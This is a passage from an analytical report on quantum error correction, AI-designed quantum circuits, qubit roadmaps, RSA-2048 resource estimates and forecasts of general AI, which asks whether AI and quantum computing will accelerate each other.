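Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) presented AlphaQubit's successor, AlphaQubit 2, in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. In simulations of a distance-23 code with 1,057 physical qubits, it made one logical error in about 14 billion cycles, or almost four hours if each cycle lasts a microsecond. That is roughly the accuracy needed to factor large numbers, but this version takes 30 microseconds to decode each cycle. A smaller version takes less than a microsecond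 per cycle for codes up to distance 11, where it makes a logical error about every quarter of a second. Both versions also worked well on data recorded from Willow, which has only reached distance 7.

Google's decoders were therefore either accurate enough for large calculations or fast enough for superconducting qubits, but not both. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a decoder that splits the work into parts and can keep up with these qubits at distance 25 on a single AI chip. However, it was trained only up to distance 7, so this result doesn't show that it is accurate at distance 25.

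*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides et al., 2026) tests a neural decoder called Cascade on the surface code and on newer codes that need fewer qubits. On one of the newer codes, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical qubits plus those used for checks, Cascade made about 17 times fewer logical errors than Relay, a leading fast decoder. On the surface code, Cascade reached an error rate of about one in a billion at distance 15, while standard matching needed distance 19, so Cascade needed about 40% fewer physical qubits.

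Most of that saving doesn't require AI. In the same tests, each step up in distance reduced errors by a factor of 5.0 with standard matching, 7.8 with correlated matching and 8.4 with Cascade. Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per cycle, which is fast enough for machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms but not for superconducting ones. One of its developers, Mikhail Lukin, cofounded QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines.

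Training the largest Cascade model took about 200 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or $600 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient foundation decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computing* that such decoders can need thousands of chip-hours even at modest distances, and that the number rises steeply with size. They reduce the training time by starting each larger decoder from the weights of a smaller one. At distance 19, a decoder trained from scratch was still no better than chance after 2,000 training steps, while one that started from a smaller decoder was more than 99% accurate within 750. Theיי latter's final error rate was about 15% lower than that of correlated matching. Even thousands of chip-hours are far fewer than the million that Meta used to train LLaMA.

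### Circuits, calibration and proofs

AI also helps design quantum circuits. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor-Quantum, which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits with fewer T gates. It matched the best human designs for some arithmetic used in Shor's algorithm. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to optimize the circuits for the experiment on molecular shapes. In this system, language models write programs and improve them through repeated testing.

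Machine learning is well suited to calibrating quantum chips because their best settings drift over time. Engineers normally have to stop the computer to readjust them. In 2025 a Google team used the error-correction checks as a training signal for a program that adjusted the settings while the chip was running. When the researchers deliberately introduced drift, the program made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable.

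Language models have started to help with theory too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of using GPT-5 on a proof with his colleague Freek Witteveen. They were studying how reliable a quantum computer can become at checking a proposed solution that is itself a quantum state. GPT-5's first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after several more attempts it suggested a useful formula. He thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. In his view, the model couldn't yet write a whole paper correctly, but "it can help you get unstuck". He was judging the models of September 2025, and the best models have improved considerably since.

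In a more important result from 2026, Gu and colleagues used a neural network decoder as a research tool. The standard formula predicts that, for the code with 12 logical qubits, halving the physical error rate should reduce logical errors by a factor of 64. They found that at moderate error rates the reduction is about 2,000-fold. Very few of the smallest combinations of errors that can defeat the code exist, so most failures require larger combinations, each much less likely. Earlier decoders failed too often on small combinations to show this clearly. If the result holds on real machines, engineers may need fewer qubits than they had planned for. People designed the network and worked out the explanation for the result.

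### Whether the loop closes

The table shows how far each link has got and what it improves.

| Link | Evidence so far | Size of the gain | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum simulation to training data | Demonstrated only for systems that ordinary computers can also simulate | Unknown | Models of molecules and materials |
| Echo measurements to molecular structure | Beyond known ordinary methods for random circuits, but not yet for molecules | About 13,000-fold in time for random circuits, by Google's estimate | Models of molecules |
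| Learning from quantum states | Demonstrated on states prepared on a chip | Exponentially fewer measurements | Scientific models |
| Quantum simulation to better AI chips | None | Unknown, probably after a decade or more | AI in general |
| Neural decoders to quantum computers | Tested on simulations and recorded data | About 40% fewer qubits than with standard matching, much less compared with correlated matching | Quantum computers |
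| AI in design, calibration and theory | Demonstrated in individual cases | From a week or two of experts' time to 3.5 times better stability | Quantum computers |

Better chips would help AI in general. Faster training on quantum computers would too, but no known quantum algorithm speeds up training for large models.

AI and quantum computing can improve each other and still gain almost nothing from the feedback. Suppose that making AI 10% better makes quantum computers 4% better, and that making quantum computers 10% better makes AI 1% better. An initial 10% improvement in AI then leads to a further 0.4% improvement in AI, then 0.016%, and so on, for a total of just over 10.4%.

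If a 1% improvement in AI improves quantum computers by *a*%, and a 1% improvement in quantum computers improves AI by *b*%, the feedback between them multiplies the initial improvement by 1/(1 − *ab*), provided that *ab* is less than 1. If *ab* is 0.5, the initial improvement doubles. If *ab* is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and progress can sustain itself. At present, better quantum computers barely improve general AI, so *b* and *ab* are both close to zero, however much AI helps quantum engineers.

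The time each round takes also matters. If each round doubled the performance of AI chips but took ten years, the gain would be about 7% a year. Performance per dollar is already improving by about 49% a year without quantum computers.

This calculation treats *b* as fixed, but *b* could rise sharply once quantum computers are large enough to run useful algorithms. AI might even help find the missing algorithm for training large models. That would be the strongest version of the feedback argument, because a single discovery by AI could let quantum computers help train AI in turn. But an AI system capable of this could probably also find better ways to train models on ordinary chips, which developers could use immediately.

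AI can help quantum computing even if quantum computers never help AI. Better decoders developed with AI could bring useful quantum computers forward by years, making them more likely to arrive before general AI. Even then, quantum computers would bring general AI closer only if they were useful for developing it.

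## When useful quantum computers may arrive, set against forecasts of general AI

The fifth premise of the convergence argument is that useful quantum computers will arrive early enough to matter. Several companies plan a first fault-tolerant machine for 2029. Forecasts of general AI range from the end of this decade to the middle of the century or later, so quantum computers could easily come first. But the first ones will be far too small to train a large model, and nobody can predict when a machine that could do so will arrive, because nobody has found a suitable algorithm.

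### How good logical qubits are in late 2026

The lowest published error rate for a logical qubit comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit computer, which uses trapped barium ions. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit in codes of three sizes. They found 550 errors per million rounds of checking at distance 3, 38 at distance 5, and 5 at distance 7. Each step up in distance cut errors about twelvefold, compared with about twofold on Google's Willow chip.

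The figure for distance 7 is uncertain because only three of 29,000 runs failed, each lasting 20 rounds. The true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per million. This code also spreads one logical qubit over 37 ions and uses 36 more for the checks, so Helios can hold only one logical qubit of this quality.

Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. At distance 5, operations on two logical qubits failed about 7 times in 100,000. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate needed for the first useful calculations between one per million operations and one per 100 million. Reaching even the higher of those rates would require about a 70-fold reduction. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, an outside researcher, called the memory result impressive but said it remains to be seen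 whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations (quoted in *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, The Vanguard USA, 2026).

The same article reports Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error in a trillion. The measured trend roughly supports this. Reducing the error rate from 5 per million to one in a trillion takes a little over six twelvefold steps, which requires a code distance of 19 to 21. A code of that size uses 271 to 331 ions per logical qubit, or about 30,000 for 100 logical qubits. The checks would double that number unless the machine reuses the same ions for many of them. The projection also assumes that the twelvefold improvement continues in codes much larger than any Quantinuum has run.

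Trapped-ion computers are accurate but slow. Lavasani and colleagues' fastest decoders take a few hundred microseconds per round, which they say is ten times faster than the machine produces new check results. Each round of checks therefore takes several milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on a superconducting chip.

### What counts as an error-corrected computation

Companies count logical qubits in different ways. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that a team from IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. The team's paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes error detection, whereas Rojas says that error correction made the result trustworthy. With only 76 physical qubits, the team had enough redundancy to detect many errors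 but not to correct them. They discarded the runs that failed a check, and in the remaining runs the fidelity was at least 0.349, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended state.

Discarding bad runs works only for short calculations. If one run in ten passes every check, a calculation twice as long passes about once in 100 runs, and one ten times as long about once in ten billion. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes a similar case, in which the company Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a code that can detect errors but not correct them.

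Computations that correct errors are much smaller. Berthusen and colleagues ran random sequences of operations on two logical qubits through up to 27 rounds of correction. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase used up to 12 logical qubits to run QAOA, the optimization method, and also ran a version of HHL. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers say they used fault-tolerant components but did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation.

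In many of these experiments, an ordinary computer worked out the errors after the run had ended. In a long calculation, this must happen during the run, because the result of one measurement often determines the next operation. In December 2026, Quantinuum announced a computation in which graphics processors decoded errors quickly enough to guide seven choices of the next operation, giving 128 possible paths.

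### Roadmaps and the record so far

The table compares the main developers' targets with what they promised earlier.

| Developer | Target | Earlier promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | First fault-tolerant machine, Starling, in 2029 | Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023, then a 4,158-qubit system in 2025 | Delivered the three chips on time, then replaced the larger system with a different design |
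| Quantinuum | Fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, by 2029 | Tenfold yearly gains for five years from 2020 in quantum volume, a combined measure of size and accuracy | Met |
| Google | Useful error-corrected machine by 2029 | The same target, announced in 2021 | Not yet due; Willow has 105 qubits |
| IonQ | Two million physical qubits by 2030 | A score of 64 in 2025 on its own measure of useful qubits | Met |
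| Microsoft | A useful machine in "years, not decades" | A commercial quantum computer within five years of 2018 | Missed |
| PsiQuantum | A large machine in Brisbane, first planned for 2027 | A million qubits by about 2025 | Missed |

Quantum computing developers have often met their targets for the size or accuracy of a chip, but they have done worse at predicting when a useful machine will arrive, because that depends on every part working together. The 2029 targets are for useful machines, so they are probably optimistic. However, earlier promises were made before anyone had shown that larger error-correcting codes reduce errors as the theory predicts.

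DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, runs the most thorough outside check. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative assesses whether any approach can reach "utility scale", where the value of the machine's computations exceeds its cost, by 2033. Companies first describe a design, then spend a year planning it in detail, and finally let government experts test their hardware. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists 11 companies at the planning stage.

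In October 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to the final stage of its quantum benchmarking programme, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The programme's manager, Micah Stoutimore, said "we increasingly expect that someone will build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033", according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. His opinion deserves weight because his team has seen plans and prototype data that outsiders haven't. But the companies advanced mainly because their plans were credible, and the tests of their hardware have only begun. Quantinuum was not among the four, but companies entered the programme at different times, so its absence is weak evidence about its chances. IonQ says its testing will run through 2029 under an agreement worth up to $300 million, most of which depends on later funding decisions.

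### How many qubits it takes to break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used encryption method that an attacker could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. Researchers estimate the machine this would take in five steps:

1. They count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates that the algorithm uses.
2. They calculate how rare errors must be for the whole run to succeed.
3. They choose a code distance that achieves this, which determines the number of physical qubits per logical qubit.
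4. They add space for moving qubits around and for preparing the special states that Toffoli gates use up.
5. They calculate the running time from the speed of the hardware.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring would take about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates. With the surface code at distance 27, each logical qubit needs about 1,570 physical qubits, for a total of nearly 10 million. Other requirements raised the total to about 20 million, and the run would take eight hours. They assumed one error per thousand operations and a microsecond per round of checks. A 2012 estimate was about a billion physical qubits.

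In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million physical qubits, with the same assumptions about the hardware. He used a form of approximate arithmetic that handles the number being factored in small pieces, so the algorithm needs only about 1,400 logical qubits. He also packed idle qubits more densely and used a less resource-intensive way of preparing the special states. But the algorithm uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates and takes nearly a week. The earlier estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours comes to 160 million qubit-hours, and just under a million qubits for just under a week is about the same, so most of the reduction comes from using a smaller machine for longer. In 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with under 100,000 physical qubits, based on codes that store more logical qubits in the same space but need connections between distant qubits.

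These estimates are sensitive to the error rate. Nasir and Ahmad (2026), in *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates*, calculate that large superconducting chips typically make about four errors per thousand two-qubit operations, rather than one. Using measured rates raises their median estimate 4.6-fold, and the highest plausible qubit count is about forty times the lowest. They deliberately assume that typical machines are somewhat worse than the best published ones, which makes their estimate more pessimistic.

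The effect is so large because the surface code works only below about ten errors per thousand operations, and each step up in code distance reduces logical errors less near that limit. At one error per thousand, each step reduces them about tenfold, so a trillionfold reduction takes 12 steps. At four per thousand, each step reduces them only 2.5-fold, and the same reduction takes 30 steps. The code distance is then about 2.5 times as large, which takes about six times as many physical qubits because their number grows with the square of the distance.

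Speed matters just as much. If each round of error checks took a millisecond instead of a microsecond, as it might on a fast trapped-ion machine, Gidney's week-long calculation would take almost 20 years unless the machine did more of the work in parallel.

### Why a machine that can factor may be useless for learning

Factoring suits quantum computers unusually well. The input is a single 2,048-bit number, and the answer is just as short and easy to check. The problem also contains a repeating pattern that interference can reveal. Training a language model, by contrast, takes in trillions of tokens and produces billions of weights or more, and nobody has found a comparable pattern in human writing.

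Breaking RSA-2048 also takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 250 Toffoli gates, so the 6.5 billion gates in Gidney's calculation would be enough for 26 million multiplications. A small language model with a billion weights needs nearly forty times as many multiplications to process one token (a fragment of text). A machine that could break RSA-2048 in a week would therefore need most of a year to do the arithmetic for one token. To be useful for training, a quantum algorithm would have to avoid doing these multiplications one by one.

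Official programmes also treat usefulness and code-breaking as separate questions. In a Q&A published by DARPA (2025), a company asks about a machine that could break codes but would have no industrial use, and DARPA encourages it to apply if the government would be interested. The US Department of Energy has chosen eight problems, none of them machine learning, for judging whether the first fault-tolerant machines are scientifically relevant. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*, seven concern chemistry, materials and subatomic physics, and the eighth covers linear and differential equations, with uses such as weather forecasting.

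The department wants machines with 100 to 200 logical qubits in 2028, capable of hundreds of millions of operations. If each multiplication takes 250 Toffoli gates, even 500 million gates would allow only two million multiplications. Such a machine could still simulate molecules that ordinary computers can't, so its most likely contribution to AI is training data for scientific models.

### Independent forecasts of quantum computers

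In 2020 Jaime Sevilla, who now directs Epoch AI, and the physicist Jess Riedel published one of the few statistical forecasts of progress in quantum computing. They combined the qubit numbers and error rates of existing machines into one measure, roughly the number of physical qubits divided by the number needed for each error-corrected logical qubit. They assumed that exponential progress would continue. They estimated a chance of under 5% that superconducting hardware would run a proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and of under 5% that a machine able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. They described their assumptions as generally optimistic.

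The first forecast has held up fairly well. By the end of 2025, Google had shown error-corrected storage and simple logical operations on superconducting chips, but not a long fault-tolerant calculation. The forecast for 2039 looks less secure because it extrapolated hardware improvements, and much of the progress since then has come from better algorithms. If the number of good qubits doubles every two years, Gidney's twentyfold reduction in the number needed would alone bring the date forward by almost nine years, though the calculation would take about a week.

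Surveys of experts give earlier dates. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani regularly ask specialists when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In 2024, their average estimate of the chance of this happening within ten years was 19% to 34%, depending on how Mosca and Piani interpreted the answers. In 2025, it was 28% to 49%. According to The Vanguard USA, the US Government Accountability Office says most industry experts expect a code-breaking machine eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Many of these experts work on quantum computers, so they know the field well but may be too hopeful about it.

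Spiropulu and Neven predict in a caption that AI and quantum computing will merge "well before" AI turns one hundred, but in their essay's closing sentence they say only that the merger will have happened by then.

### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI differ even more, partly because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Its forecasters give median dates from about 2028 to the early 2030s for an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. They expect an AI that does nearly all intellectual work to come later, with automated research shortening the gap.

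In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028. The system would have to pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn a difficult video game. The median forecast for a stronger version, which would have to pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions, was October 2032. This report's definition of general AI doesn't require such physical work.

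The Forecasting Research Institute uses one of the most demanding definitions of general AI: a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would push the experts' median beyond 2050.

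| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Quantinuum | A first fault-tolerant quantum computer | 2029 |
| DARPA's programme manager | A quantum computer worth more than it costs | Increasingly expected by 2033 |
| Mosca and Piani's experts (2025) | A quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 in 24 hours | 28% to 49% within ten years |
| Sevilla and Riedel (2020) | A superconducting machine that can factor RSA-2048 | Under 5% before 2039 |
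| AI Futures Project | An AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company | About 2028 to the early 2030s |
| Metaculus | An AI that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Whether AI forecasters consider quantum computing

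Quantum computing plays almost no part in published models of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's model covers ordinary compute, researchers' labour and the automation of research. Epoch AI's study of scaling up to 2030 covers electricity, chips, data and delays inside large training runs. Forecasters in surveys and on prediction sites are free to take quantum computing into account, but the results don't show whether they do.

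Forecasters rarely explain this omission. It is easy to justify in forecasts that end around 2030, since no quantum computer will be large enough by then to affect training, but harder to justify in a forecast of 2050. Sevilla, who has studied both fields, is unusually well placed to judge. In 2019 Sevilla and Moreno listed whether reliable quantum computers would arrive before general AI as an open question. They thought quantum computing would be an accelerator but would bring few new ideas.

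A researcher who builds quantum computers gave more specific reasons in a 2013 forum discussion, *Is research on quantum computing likely to accelerate AGI timelines?* The researcher was undecided between two predictions: that general AI would come before quantum computers with more than 40 entangled qubits, or that quantum computers would speed it up only slightly. The researcher expected large quantum computers to greatly help chemistry and physics, but found it hard to connect those gains with building a general AI, and thought quantum algorithms would probably remain a niche. The first prediction has failed, since Helios has 98 qubits, but the reasons for the second still hold. The researcher also warned that people had been similarly pessimistic about ordinary computers shortly before they spread everywhere.

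### What each order of arrival would mean

If general AI comes first, the convergence argument fails, but general AI might help useful quantum computers arrive sooner. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a Czech news roundup, describes work by researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra in which language models designed fault-tolerant circuits. In eight tasks, the designs reduced a combined measure of qubits and running time by a factor of between about 4 and more than 9,100, compared with known reference designs. In one task, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. Existing models can greatly reduce the hardware needed this way, so a general AI might reduce it much further, although people or robots would still have to build and test the machines.

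Quantum computers would have the most time to contribute to general AI if they arrived long before it. If the first fault-tolerant machine arrived in 2029 and general AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, researchers would have 21 years to build larger machines and test learning algorithms on them. That time could be valuable because today's machines are too small for such tests. A quantum speedup would also bring general AI forward by more years if the growth of ordinary compute had slowed by then. People who expect general AI to take decades therefore have more reason to take quantum computing seriously than people who expect it soon.

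Even then, an early quantum computer would not be enough without a practical algorithm for training AI on it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that general AI would otherwise arrive after 2040, a 50% chance that large fault-tolerant machines exist by 2035, and a 10% chance that somebody has found such an algorithm by then. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 2.5%. They probably aren't, because rapid progress in AI would help with both the hardware and the algorithm. But it would also bring general AI closer, leaving less time to use them.

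If useful quantum computers and general AI arrive within a few years of each other, quantum computing will probably do little to bring general AI closer, because developers would spend part of that time getting access to scarce machines and adapting their training methods. The first machines would also have only a few hundred logical qubits. They might produce useful data on molecules during those years, but new chip materials based on those data would come too late to help.
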